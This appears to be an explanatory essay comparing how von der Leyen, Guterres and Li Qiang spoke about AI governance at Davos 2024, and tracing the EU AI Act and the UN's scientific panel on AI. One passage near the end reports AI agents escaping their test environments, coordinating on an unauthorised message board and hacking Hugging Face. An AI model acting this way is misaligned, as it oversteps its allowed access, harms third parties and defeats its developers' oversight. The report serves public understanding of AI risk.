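# Von der Leyen, Guterres and Li Qiang on AI governance at Davos 2024

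## The Davos meeting of January 2024 and the three speakers

Three political leaders spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum (WEF) in Davos, Switzerland, on 16 and 17 January 2024: Li Qiang, the Premier of China; Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission; and António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. But Li talked mostly about trade and the Chinese economy, von der Leyen gave much of her time to Ukraine and energy, and Guterres gave much of his to climate change, war and the reform of international institutions.

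The three speakers are worth comparing because each represented a body with its own plan for AI. The European Union was about to adopt a broad law on the technology, the AI Act. China had published its own proposals in October 2023. Guterres wanted the UN to have a leading role in global governance, meaning the rules, institutions and habits of cooperation that states use to handle shared problems without a world government. They spoke from the same platform, about a day apart and under the same official theme, so the occasion explains little of the difference between them. None of the three was an American official, although American companies had built most of the leading AI models of the time.

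### The WEF and its special addresses

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer, founded the World Economic Forum (WEF) in 1971. It describes itself as an international institution for public-private cooperation (World Economic Forum, 2015). Legally, it is a Swiss foundation. Switzerland's cabinet recognised it in December 2014 as an "other international body", a category in the country's law on international organisations, according to the Swiss government's *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015). Despite this recognition, the WEF is not an organisation of states like the UN and has no power to make rules for anyone.

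The Davos meeting brings political and business leaders together for a week each January. The 2024 meeting drew close to 3,000 participants from 120 countries to more than 200 sessions, according to the WEF's *In pictures* (Feingold, 2024). Participants do not vote or negotiate a treaty. "The idea is getting people together," wrote Kinnard and Keaten in *At Davos, leaders talked big on rebuilding trust*, the Associated Press account of the week. The WEF calls a leader's solo speech in the main hall a "special address", and the host sometimes asks questions afterwards. The speech does not bind the speaker or the audience, and a promise made in it matters only as far as the speaker's office has the power to act on it at home.

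The format also affects what counts as part of the speech, which matters for Li. His prepared text, *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024), mentions AI once, listing it with cloud computing and blockchain among the new technologies that China is applying faster. He discussed AI governance later, in answer to questions from Schwab, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). A WEF round-up, *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), quotes Li on AI as speaking "in his special address", which is accurate only if the address includes the questions. The WEF's press release of the same day, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Lays Out Proposals for Rebuilding Global Trust* (World Economic Forum, 2024), does not mention AI. Von der Leyen and Guterres, by contrast, had both written AI into their speeches. Li's staff may well have known Schwab's questions in advance, so he may have prepared his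 answer, but AI was plainly not what he had come to Davos to discuss.

### What each speaker could deliver

Only Li was a head of government in the strict sense. The Premier leads the State Council, China's cabinet, which directs the ministries and can issue administrative regulations. On paper this gave him the most direct power of the three. But the State Council works under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, whose general secretary, Xi Jinping, is also head of state and ranks above the Premier. Xi himself had launched China's proposals on AI governance, and early in his Davos speech Li quoted Xi's general view of the state of the world. Li could therefore state Chinese policy with authority but was unlikely to set a new direction for it. His presence was still significant. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, noted that he would be the most senior Chinese official to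 attend since Xi in 2017.

Von der Leyen headed the European Commission, the EU's executive. With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend the proposal and decide whether to adopt it. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement in December 2023, but neither institution had formally adopted the text when she spoke. She could explain the law's purpose and what the Commission meant to do with it, but she could not enact it.

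Of the three speakers, Guterres had the widest constituency but the least power to make decisions. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer", while its 193 member states make the decisions. All of them can vote in the General Assembly, but most of its resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can impose obligations, but any of its five permanent members, which include China and the United States, can veto a resolution. A Secretary-General can call meetings, appoint advisers and make proposals to governments. Guterres had already appointed an advisory body on AI, and his request in Davos also fitted these limits. He said the UN should play "a central convening role", according to UNRIC's *Special Address to the World Economic Forum* (2024), the transcript from the UN's regional information centre.

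### The order of events and the theme

Li spoke on the morning of Tuesday 16 January and was the first to give a special address, according to the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua, *In Davos, Chinese premier shares view on tackling global challenges*, 2024). A timetable from the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2024) listed him at 10:50 local time and von der Leyen at 11:20. She was in the hall for his speech, in an audience that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs put at about 1,500. She did not reply to him in her own address (von der Leyen, *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum*, 2024). She mentioned China twice, once as the country on which Russia now depends and once as a place with a lower concentration of AI engineers than Europe. Li then had lunch with the heads of 14 multinational companies, including Walmart, Intel and Siemens. Guterres spoke the next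 day and mentioned neither Li nor von der Leyen.

All three speakers addressed the meeting's theme, "Rebuilding Trust", but they meant different things by it. Li said that trust between countries had made globalisation possible but had since worn away, and he offered five proposals for economic cooperation to restore it. One was that scientific and technological advances should not be used to "restrict or contain" other countries' development. Von der Leyen looked to cooperation between governments and business, above all in democracies, and presented the AI Act as a way to build trust in AI. Guterres said that people were losing faith in governments and institutions. He attributed this to states' failure to act together on dangers such as climate change and AI, and called for deep reform of global governance.

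The organisers divided the meeting's theme into four parts, one of which was about AI. Euronews (2024) gave its title as "Artificial intelligence as a driving force for the economy and society", which emphasises growth more than danger, but company heads also talked about safety. According to Whiting, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, welcomed the high standard to which the public was holding AI developers but said the only way to manage the risks was to put the technology "in the hands of people", while Satya Nadella of Microsoft said developers had to think about unintended consequences from the start.

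### The Global Risks Report 2024

Just before the meeting, the World Economic Forum (WEF) published *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), its yearly survey of what worries experts and decision-makers. Von der Leyen built part of her speech on it. The report ranks 34 risks by how severe respondents expected them to be over the next two years and the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation came first over two years and fifth over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the WEF defined as the intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI, came 29th over two years and sixth over ten.

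| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 |
| Extreme weather events | 2 | 1 |
| Societal polarization | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber insecurity | 4 | 8 |
| Technological power concentration | 12 | 12 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 6 |

The WEF collected the answers from its own networks between 4 September and 9 October 2023. It received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490 after removing duplicates and those that were too hasty or incomplete. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 for each of the two periods, and the WEF ranked the risks by the simple average of the scores. In total, 1,312 people scored at least one risk. Of the whole sample, 48% worked in the private sector, 19% in academia and 12% in government, while 38% lived in Europe and 5% in Eastern Asia. The ranking therefore reflects the opinions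 of a fairly European and business-minded group and is not a forecast. The ranks alone also do not show how far apart the average scores were.

The jump from 29th to sixth place suggests that respondents saw the main harms of AI as some years away, but the categories overlap, and a good part of the short-term worry about AI was probably counted under misinformation in the main ranking. In a separate question, the WEF asked respondents to pick up to five of 20 risks as the most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" was chosen by 53%, second only to extreme weather at 66%.

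Von der Leyen told her audience that the top concern of "the global business community" for the next two years was disinformation and misinformation, "followed closely by polarisation within our societies". Disinformation and misinformation did rank first in the survey, but extreme weather came second and polarisation third. She left out extreme weather just after saying that the top concern was "not conflict or climate". About half of the respondents worked outside business. Her later remark that AI was among the top potential risks of the next decade matches the survey's ranking.

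The survey also covered the choice between national and international rules. Respondents could name up to three approaches with the most potential to reduce each risk they had scored 6 or 7 over ten years. For the adverse outcomes of AI, 54% named national and local regulation and 51% research and development. AI is not among the ten risks for which respondents most often named global treaties. The tenth risk had 55%, so support for an AI treaty may have been only slightly lower, and AI's absence from the list is weak evidence against one. The WEF warned that a fragmented approach to regulating frontier technologies was unlikely to stop their most dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also thought that the first steps towards a universal framework for AI "seem to be faltering", and pointed to pressure on the AI Act from governments and companies. The news articles it cited predated the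 political agreement of December 2023, so its judgement of the Act was already out of date when published.

### International rules on AI in January 2024

When the three spoke, no international treaty written specifically for AI was in force, but governments had agreed on several non-binding texts within a few weeks of each other. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate in studying the risks. Von der Leyen and Guterres both attended, while China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. Later summits in the series were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies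 that does not include China, had begun its own talks in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. These talks, known as the Hiroshima process, produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Since 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on how they apply the code through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

On the same day in October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave US federal agencies a set of instructions. One directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government. The order was national policy, but it applied to the most important companies, and for the moment it gave the United States firmer requirements for such models than the G7 code did. A president can revoke an executive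 order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

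## Ursula von der Leyen: the EU AI Act as a way to build trust

The European Union was working on a law, the AI Act, which would be harder to undo than an executive order. Negotiators had settled its main terms about five weeks before von der Leyen came to Davos, but she left it to the end of her remarks on AI, after speaking mostly about industry.

### What she said about AI

Von der Leyen raised AI while discussing disinformation, the top short-term concern in the WEF's survey. She said the EU had responded with the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that makes large online platforms responsible for the content they "promote and propagate". She thought this mattered even more with generative AI, but did not explain how a law on platforms would deal with falsehoods made by AI.

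The survey also ranked AI among the top risks of the next decade. Von der Leyen mentioned this in one sentence and never said what the risks were. She said AI was "also a very significant opportunity" if people used it responsibly. She called herself a "tech-optimist" and said, as a doctor by training, that AI was already revolutionising healthcare. She said it could also raise productivity at unprecedented speed, and that "the global race is already on". Europe had to "up its game", she argued, because its competitiveness would depend on businesses using AI in their daily work. Even her definition of responsible AI included productivity, along with enhancing human capabilities and serving society.

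She then offered start-ups and small firms access to the EU's supercomputers to develop, train and test large AI models. They would also get access to common European data spaces, where companies and public bodies share data under agreed rules, and to large amounts of data in all the EU's languages. She thought Europe could lead in industrial AI, by which she meant using AI to make critical infrastructure "intelligent and sustainable". She turned to the AI Act only after this, and it took up about 100 of the roughly 400 words she said about AI after bringing up the survey. She did not mention job losses, weapons or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems.

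Von der Leyen compared the EU's supercomputer offer to what Microsoft was doing for ChatGPT, which made the offer look stronger than it was. Microsoft had built machines specifically for OpenAI, while the EU's supercomputers served many users, mainly in scientific research. In the November 2023 TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, a Microsoft machine came third and the best European one, LUMI in Finland, came fifth.

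### The figure of 200,000 engineers

Von der Leyen also said that Europe had nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, "a greater concentration than in the United States and China". She named no source, but the figure very probably comes from Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm that published a study of European tech workers in June 2023. Sequoia's *A Talented Home for AI* uses almost the same wording. The firm counted about 195,000 engineers with some AI experience, but only around 43,000 dedicated practitioners.

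The comparison with other countries concerns the dedicated practitioners. Their share of all engineers was 30% higher in Europe than in the United States and three times as high as in China, according to Sequoia's *Atlas* (2023). fDi Intelligence, a business publication, reported Sequoia's underlying figures as 1.4% of software engineers in Europe, 1.1% in the United States and 0.5% in China. Von der Leyen therefore applied a comparison about a small group to the headcount of a much larger one. A country with more engineers can also have more AI experts even if they make up a smaller share.

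The study's "Europe" also extended beyond the EU. According to Sequoia's *Methodology*, it included Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which had left the EU in 2020. London had about 20,000 of the engineers, more than twice as many as any other city. The data came from public LinkedIn and GitHub profiles. LinkedIn had closed its main service in China in 2021, so the Chinese figure may well be too low.

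*Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024), published by the Berlin think tank Interface six months after Davos, repeated the claim about concentration. It also found that European countries were losing significant AI talent to the United States, although of the six countries it examined closely, only France lost more people than it gained. Interface's *talent in talent out*, which tracked more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals, found that the United States and India dominate in absolute numbers. Europe's strength in AI talent was real, but smaller than von der Leyen's audience would have gathered.

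### The argument from trust

Her case for the AI Act took two sentences. The Act "builds trust by looking at high-risk cases", and that trust "enables companies to innovate in all other fields". Put together with what she had said about competitiveness, the argument runs as follows:

1. Europe's future prosperity depends on businesses adopting AI.
2. Businesses and the public hold back from a technology that they do not trust.
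3. Most of the distrust comes from a small number of dangerous uses.
4. Strict rules for those uses make people trust AI in general.
5. Companies can then innovate everywhere else, where the law asks little of them.

Her argument holds only if distrust slows adoption and comes from a few uses of AI, though she said neither. It has some merit. Most people take medicines without knowing how they work, because they believe a regulator has checked them. But a medicine regulator checks every medicine, while the AI Act's strict requirements cover only some uses of AI. Someone who feels safer about hiring software may still distrust a chatbot that gives wrong answers. People also have little reason to rely on the rules until they take effect and authorities enforce them.

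The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk. The dates below reflect the 2026 changes.

| Level of risk | Example | What the Act does | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Bans the practice | 2 February 2025 |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Requires risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
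| Limited | Chatbots | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Adds no specific requirements | None |

Von der Leyen's only example of a high-risk use was real-time biometric identification, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a police list. The Act is stricter than she suggested. It regulates high-risk uses, but it bans the police from using real-time identification in public spaces, except for narrow purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Negotiators had already agreed on this ban in December 2023. Other remote biometric identification does count as high-risk.

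Her claim that companies could innovate freely in all other fields was also too simple. Parliament and the Council had added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the rules for these models depend on what a model can do, not on how someone uses it. They do not fit her picture of a law aimed at a few dangerous uses, and she left them out, although they had been among the most disputed points of the negotiations.

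She called the Act "the first of its kind anywhere in the world". That description is fair if she meant a general law covering AI across the economy, but China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The Act was not yet law when she spoke. Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### Cooperation and the speech of September 2023

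Von der Leyen called for global collaboration, mainly with companies. She said Europe "can and must take the lead", which on AI meant setting an example of responsible use. She proposed no treaty, international body or common standard for AI, and did not mention the Bletchley summit or the Hiroshima process, although the EU had taken part in both.

The Act has legal force outside the EU because it covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market or whose system's output people use in the EU, as the law firm Cooley points out. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply, even if its own government opposes the law. The EU can therefore influence foreign companies without an international agreement, but the Act does not affect systems that stay outside the European market.

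Schwab's only question was about her phrase "de-risk, not decouple", which referred to China. According to the WEF's transcript, *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full* (2024), she replied that Europe did not want to cut its ties with China but needed more suppliers. She said China's preparations for export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite had not been "trust-building". Neither she nor Schwab applied the point to AI. In *The Transformative Consequences of Risk* (2024), the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer argued that Li offered evidence of success as a reason to trust China, whereas she measured trust against an ideal of good risk management by officials and experts. His account of her view fits her remarks on the AI Act well, but it has little to do with her offer to start-ups.

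Four months earlier, she had taken the dangers of AI much more seriously. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), to the European Parliament, she warned against underestimating "the very real threats" and read out a statement by hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the IPCC, the UN-backed body that assesses climate science. She also wanted "minimum global standards" for the safe and ethical use of AI.

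At Davos, von der Leyen did not mention extinction, the panel or the global standards. She still talked about the AI Act and the supercomputers, which she had first offered to start-ups in the September speech. Nothing she said at Davos suggests that she had changed her mind about the dangers. The difference is more likely due to her audience, which was now company heads rather than legislators. The UN had also appointed its advisory body on AI in the meantime, and later set up its own scientific panel.

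### From supercomputers to gigafactories

She acted quickly on the supercomputers. On 24 January 2024, eight days after the speech, the Commission presented a support package for AI start-ups that included the first plans for AI Factories. These are centres built around the EU's supercomputers where companies and researchers can get computing time, data and expert help. According to Interface's *technical tiers in ai talent*, the centres are in 17 member states.

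At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a much bigger plan called InvestAI, a programme meant to bring together €200 billion for AI. Of this, €150 billion was to come from companies and investors and €50 billion from the new EU initiative, according to European Newsroom, a service run by European news agencies. The programme included €20 billion for AI gigafactories, far larger data centres for training the most advanced models. She described it as the largest public-private partnership in the world for "trusted" AI, still using the word from Davos but now linking it to investment.

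On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and expected at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The intended users again include start-ups and small firms, as well as larger industry, universities and public authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, called access to such computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe" in an Associated Press report carried by WOKV.

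None of this is operating yet. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan was still not fully under way when EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, because member states were fighting over competitiveness spending in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. At the meeting, von der Leyen repeated the figures of seven gigafactories and about €30 billion, and estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

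### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Von der Leyen's argument rested on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, and the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

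The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. If a company follows the EU's harmonised standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, the company has to work out for itself what the law's general wording requires, and may get it wrong. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Another reason was trouble setting up national supervision, and both companies and member states had complained about the pace.

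Much of the Act stayed on schedule. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models. The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, which can now impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

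However, the effects of the delay will last longer than 16 months. Cooley notes that a company that has lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A later deadline lets more systems qualify for this exception. For example, hiring software launched in 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

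Critics attacked the Omnibus from opposite sides. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act still regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they had only bought Brussels time. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whom von der Leyen had asked to report on Europe's competitiveness, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Civil-society groups opposed the delay. European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, was among more than a hundred groups and trade unions that protested in November 2025 against the Commission's wider plan to loosen its digital laws, which they saw as a rollback of fundamental rights.

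Enforcing the rules before companies could find out how to comply would probably have produced more paperwork than safety. But people who apply for a job or a loan before December 2027 will go without the protection that was meant to earn their trust, because of a delay they had no part in. Raposo's objection is different because, if the requirements are too heavy, finished standards will clarify them without reducing the burden.

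### Whether the rules create trust

Nobody can yet compare trust in AI before and after the high-risk rules, so the evidence from surveys is indirect. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About 70% said that AI needed regulation, while only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. This supports von der Leyen's premise that distrust is widespread, but it does not show that regulation increases trust. Trust was also higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, so it seems to depend a good deal on things other than how strict the law is.

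Von der Leyen later stopped making this argument at Davos. In *Davos 2025* (2025), she listed AI first among the fields in which "the race is on" and promised to cut red tape. She also said that all continents had to grasp the opportunities of AI and manage its risks, and that on such challenges they were racing against time, not against each other. She did not mention the AI Act, although its first bans would apply 12 days later.

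Von der Leyen left the Act out again in January 2026, two months after the Commission had proposed the delay. She listed AI Factories, gigafactories and an "AI first" principle among Europe's attractions for investors, and praised European start-ups that make AI software for the battlefield. She said European companies were taking up AI "at the same pace as their US peers". If that is right, they were keeping up with, but not overtaking, competitors in a country that had no comparable federal law, and they were doing so before the Act's high-risk rules applied to any of them.

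## António Guterres: AI and climate as threats that need global governance

Guterres opened his Davos speech with the risks of AI, which von der Leyen had covered in one sentence of hers. He called climate change and the "runaway development" of AI "serious, even existential threats" and said countries seemed powerless to face them together.

### The argument of the speech

Guterres called it a paradox that governments, the media and the leaders in Davos talked constantly about climate change and AI, yet nobody had an effective global strategy for either, according to *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing* (2024), the UN's text of the speech. He blamed geopolitical divisions, which keep countries from agreeing on solutions to shared problems. He argued that even in the Cold War, rival powers had "systems in place to promote predictability", such as arms control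 and nuclear hotlines that let leaders talk directly in a crisis. Many of these systems have since decayed. He welcomed the spread of power to more countries but warned that it could deepen the divisions between them.

Guterres called for "reformed, inclusive, networked multilateralism", meaning strong international institutions that work together and give developing countries a fairer say. Existing institutions such as the Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) date from the 1940s, when many of today's member countries were still colonies.

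The Cold War supports only part of Guterres's argument. Washington and Moscow set up their 1963 hotline and negotiated the main treaties limiting nuclear missiles between themselves, without reforming the UN. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits his argument better. Almost every country has joined it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reports to the UN, check that members without nuclear weapons do not build them.

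Climate change is also an awkward example, because it already had the institutions that AI lacked in 2024: a scientific panel since 1988, a UN treaty since 1992 and a yearly conference, which Guterres had attended weeks before. He still complained that countries were "hellbent on raising emissions". Institutions alone do not produce cooperation, and countries too divided to cooperate may also be too divided to reform their institutions. Guterres did not say how to solve this problem, but he pointed to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders that the UN would host that September.

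### The harms he named and the IMF study

Guterres spoke only briefly about AI itself. He said that every new version of generative AI raises the risk of "serious unintended consequences" and that AI was very likely to worsen inequality. He also said that some powerful technology companies were pursuing profits with "clear disregard" for human rights and privacy. He named no company and gave no example of an unintended consequence.

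He also never explained how AI could become an existential threat, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Inequality and lost privacy are serious, but they are not existential threats. By contrast, he supported his warning about climate change by citing three degrees of warming, melting glaciers and the hottest year on record. He said little about AI that would persuade a listener who was not already worried about it.

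Guterres attributed the claim about inequality to the IMF, whose economists had published a study three days earlier. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated how many jobs are "exposed" to AI, based on the overlap between what AI applications can do and the human abilities each occupation requires. A large overlap can be good or bad for the worker, so they added an index of how well AI might complement the person instead of replacing them. The index accounts for the skills a job needs and its social, ethical and physical setting. For example, AI can read case law, but most societies will still want a human judge to give the verdict.

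| Country group | Share of jobs exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| Advanced economies | About 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 26% |
| World | Almost 40% |

In advanced economies, AI could harm about half of the exposed jobs and make the other half more productive. Poor countries have fewer exposed jobs because more of their people do manual work. The economists worried that these countries are also less prepared to benefit from AI, so the income gap between countries could grow. Within countries, they expected owners of capital to gain, and high earners too if AI mostly complements their work.

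Guterres's "very likely" was firmer than the study, in which the outcome depends largely on whom AI complements and on what governments do about it. He was closer to Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, who wrote in a blog post about the study that AI would probably worsen overall inequality in most scenarios. Cazzaniga and colleagues also made the strong assumptions that people in the same occupation do the same tasks all over the world and that those tasks don't change, so their exposure figures are more informative about the next few years than about the long run.

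### What he asked for

Guterres admitted that companies were ahead of governments in expertise and resources. He asked them to help develop a "networked and adaptive" way of governing AI, with the UN bringing everyone together. He wanted governments to work urgently with companies on risk-management frameworks for current AI and on monitoring and reducing future harms. He also called for a systematic effort to give developing economies access to AI. He did not ask for a treaty, a ban or a regulator, none of which his office could have created.

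These requests drew on the work of his advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries whom he had convened in October 2023, according to the UN. Its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), came out four weeks before Davos. The experts put off the question of which institution should govern AI and asked first what work it would have to do. They listed seven functions:

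- assessing regularly where AI is heading and what risks it brings
- making the rules of different countries and organisations fit together
- developing common standards and risk-management frameworks
- helping people everywhere to use AI for economic and social benefit
- sharing data, computing power and talent across borders
- monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating the response to emergencies
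- holding countries and companies to binding norms

Guterres's requests at Davos covered most of the list but not the last item, the only one that would let anyone force a company or government to act.

### How far the comparison with climate change holds

Climate change and AI can both cause harm across borders. Carbon dioxide from one country warms all the others, and a criminal in one country can use a model that a company trained in another. A country that limits its emissions or its AI development bears the burden alone while every country shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. Governments also need evidence that they all accept, so that they can choose remedies instead of arguing about the facts.

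Almost everyone causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so a climate agreement needs almost every country. But only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, so an agreement about those models could involve few countries, as the Cold War deals did. The support of 190 countries would matter much less if either the United States or China stayed out.

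AI risk also has no single measure like carbon dioxide, which scientists can measure in the air and governments can limit with targets in tonnes or degrees. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had catalogued some 1,600 risks from AI in seven domains, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). Nobody can combine fraud, biased hiring and loss of control into one total that countries could agree to reduce. The closest candidate is the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses it as a rough threshold for the strictest rules on general-purpose models, but it is a poor guide to how people will use them.

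Evidence is also harder to get for AI than for climate, because climate scientists can take their own measurements, while much of the best information about new AI models belongs to the companies that make them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that a panel that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss the most current information. They also warned that including more countries and topics would make such a panel slower and less coherent, and recommended several parallel efforts instead of one.

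Military rivalry may be the biggest difference between AI and climate. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some industry, but it does not fall behind in weapons. Governments see advanced AI as a source of military power, so holding back looks dangerous unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. Guterres's comparison with arms control fits this problem much better than his comparison with climate.

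The climate comparison is more useful as a guide to building a scientific panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, draws lessons from the climate and biodiversity panels for the Scientific Panel on AI that the UN created in 2025. Oweke argues that governments have to feel that a panel answers their questions, but scientists must be free to tell them things they do not want to hear. The climate panel, the IPCC, manages this with elaborate procedures, most of which the AI panel lacks.

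| | IPCC | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Role of governments | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | No approval of reports |
| Who decides the procedures | All member states | The panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs |

The IPCC's timetable would have been too slow for the AI panel. Four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a panel on that schedule would still be working on its first report about the chatbot. But the IPCC's slow approval process also makes its summaries hard for governments to dismiss, because they have approved the text themselves. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in the AI panel, but richer countries refused. Oweke also doubted that the panel could stay independent of the industry, since four of its 40 members work mainly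 for big American technology companies.

### From the advisory body to the Scientific Panel

The advisory body published its final report on 19 September 2024, according to a UN press release (2024). Its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund and a network to help poorer countries, and a small AI office within the UN. The experts did not recommend an international agency with powers of its own, but they thought states might need one later to verify and enforce rules if the risks became more serious.

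Three days later, at the Summit of the Future, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. They committed in it to setting up the panel and the dialogue, the two cheapest and least controversial of the main proposals. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on Guterres's 40 nominees for the Scientific Panel. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record of the meeting, and said the organisation should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel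 but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United States was almost alone in voting against it. The vote is better evidence of the panel's popularity than of its influence, because most of the companies whose models it has to assess are American.

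### The preliminary report and the Global Dialogue

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans its first full one for 2027. The experts covered seven fields, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. They described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may act too late if they wait for it to become clear. At the launch, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to the UN (2026).

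Bengio thus explained what Guterres had left unexplained in his 2024 speech, which is how AI could become an existential threat: people could lose control of it or use it to do enormous damage. In September the panel described a real case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that developers can lose control of their systems.

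A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticized the preliminary report because the panel had named its donors but had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions or the interests of individual members. The panel's job includes recording where scientists disagree, yet it presented a broad consensus and added only that "no member endorses every point". The disclosure problem is easy to fix, but the failure to record disagreement is more serious because governments most need to know how sure the experts are about the worst risks, and experts differ widely on this.

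The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the report came out. It brought together governments, companies, researchers and civil society on 6 and 7 July, but its mandate excluded military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The exclusion probably made the Dialogue easier for the big military powers to accept, but it also left out the area where rivalry is strongest, and civilian and military AI are hard to separate in practice. Guterres still talked about "killer robots" at the opening.

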